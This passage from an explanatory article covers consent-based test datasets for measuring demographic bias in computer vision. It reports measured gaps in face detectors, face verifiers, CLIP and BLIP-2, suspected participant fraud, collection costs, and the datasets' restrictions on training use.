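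Groups become very small when a developer combines attributes. Dividing the people by age group, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin type produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images, and the nine images in a group may show only two people.

Some participants may not be who they claim to be. Vendors paid more for people from groups that were hard to recruit, so a fraudster could earn more by submitting photographs of a stranger from one of those groups. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images, which disproportionately showed older people and people with lighter skin, so the removal worsened the existing shortage of both groups. They then searched more thoroughly for a random 400 of the 2,017 remaining people and found 14 of them online. At that rate, the same search might find about 57 of the others. Participants may have posted some of these photographs themselves, but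 each real case of fraud puts someone who never consented into a consent-based dataset.

### What the tests found

Xiang and colleagues ran existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and tracing the outline of a body. They measured the gap between two groups as:

D = 1 − (median score of the worst group) / (median score of the best group)

If the best group has a median score of 0.80 and the worst has 0.50, D is 0.375. The largest gap found between demographic groups was close to that, at 0.38. It came from a face detector called MTCNN, which did worst on men over 60 with type V skin and best on men under 30 with type I. Across all models, older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry were more often in the worst group.

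Comparing only the best and worst of many small groups makes the gaps look larger than they usually are. On average, MTCNN scored 0.63 for the darkest skin type and 0.68 for the lightest, while another detector, RetinaFace, scored 0.79 or 0.80 for each of the six skin types. So the choice of detector could also affect counts of the people in ImageNet.

In face verification, a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. The table gives the percentage of true matches each model accepted when set to accept 0.1% of false ones.

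| Model | She/her | He/him | Type VI skin | Type I skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 60 | 82 | 83 | 60 |
| ArcFace | 87 | 98 | 98 | 83 |
| CurricularFace | 97 | 99 | 99 | 94 |

Xiang and colleagues traced the gap between women and men to hairstyles, which varied more among the women. A developer could therefore try to make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces. The models' better results on dark skin are surprising, but only 69 people in this test had type I skin, the lightest type. If many of them were women, hairstyles could explain part of the skin-tone gap too.

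In Xiang and colleagues' tests, person detectors did better on darker-skinned people in FHIBE but on lighter-skinned people in FACET. For one detector, the difference in FHIBE disappeared when the tests included only pictures in which most of the body was visible. The supplement reports that models also did better on pictures from Angola than on those from Morocco, apparently because the Angolan participants stood closer to the camera and showed more of their bodies. A gap between groups in such tests may therefore come from how people posed, even when the labels are accurate.

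Two general-purpose models also showed stereotypes. CLIP gave a neutral description, such as "a photo of a person", to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she". When asked what crime a pictured person had committed, BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, was more likely to respond with words like "murder" or "theft" if the person had African or Asian ancestry. The question invites such answers, and both models are several years old, so these results are weak evidence of how the chatbots people use in 2026 behave.

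### Thirty dollars a picture

Sony bought 28,703 photographs for about $308,500 and kept just over a third of them. It rejected 5,855 for problems with the consent or copyright forms alone. Each picture it kept cost about $30, or $74 including $450,000 for quality checks, legal advice and a data platform. Neither figure covers the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project over two to three years.

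ImageNet's challenge set has 124 times as many training images as FHIBE has images, and full ImageNet has nearly 1,400 times as many. One could estimate the cost of replacing only the pictures that show people by assuming a price of $30 each and the same number of pictures per participant as in FHIBE.

| Pictures to replace | Number | Cost | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge-set images with a face | 243,000 | $7.3 million | 47,000 |
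| LAION-400M images with a labelled person | 107.5 million | $3.2 billion | 21 million |

These figures are rough, and the price might fall with practice or rise once the vendors had run out of willing participants. But a large company could afford the total in the first row, and ImageNet employed about as many workers to check its pictures as that row has participants. Finding 21 million people willing to sign a consent form would be much harder.

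Volunteers' photographs are also less varied than pictures from the web. On a measure of visual diversity, FHIBE scores 70, COCO 86 and MIAP 151. People who photograph themselves for a project tend to stand in the middle of the frame, facing the camera. Models did better on FHIBE than on web pictures in many tasks, so a model that does well on FHIBE may not do as well on pictures of a crowded street.

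### Why they are for testing

Users may not train models on FHIBE or FACET, although FHIBE's terms make an exception for tools that detect or reduce bias. One reason for the ban is that a model trained on the test pictures would score too well on them. Xiang and colleagues also want to stop anyone from using the pictures to build a program that guesses sexual orientation or an image generator that reproduces a participant's face. The ban makes a participant's withdrawal more meaningful too, because deleting a photograph from a test set is simple, while removing its influence from a trained model may require retraining the model. Google intended MIAP's boxes for training person detectors as well as for testing, but does not support using the labels to build gender or age classifiers.

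FHIBE's terms go further and forbid predicting participants' gender or race, or evaluating tools that sort people by biometric traits. Read literally, they prohibit measuring how often a gender model's predictions differ from what people say about themselves, which is what an auditor of ImageNet would most like to do with the collection. Xiang and colleagues did something similar when they compared CLIP's predictions with participants' pronouns, so a bias test may be allowed, but the boundary is unclear.

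Researchers still label strangers when they need more pictures or want to train models on them. FHIBE's terms do not allow training an ordinary face detector on it. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of each face in 16,256 images from an existing collection. They trained a face detector several times, leaving out one ethnic group each time, and found that leaving out Black people increased the disparity between groups the most.

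Other researchers want to avoid photographing people. *SynthFaces* (2026) offers computer-generated faces, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, as training data. However, the generator learned from numerical descriptions of real people's faces, and its makers do not claim a formal guarantee of privacy. Because the people pictured are not real, they cannot describe themselves, so the labels record what the generator was meant to produce.
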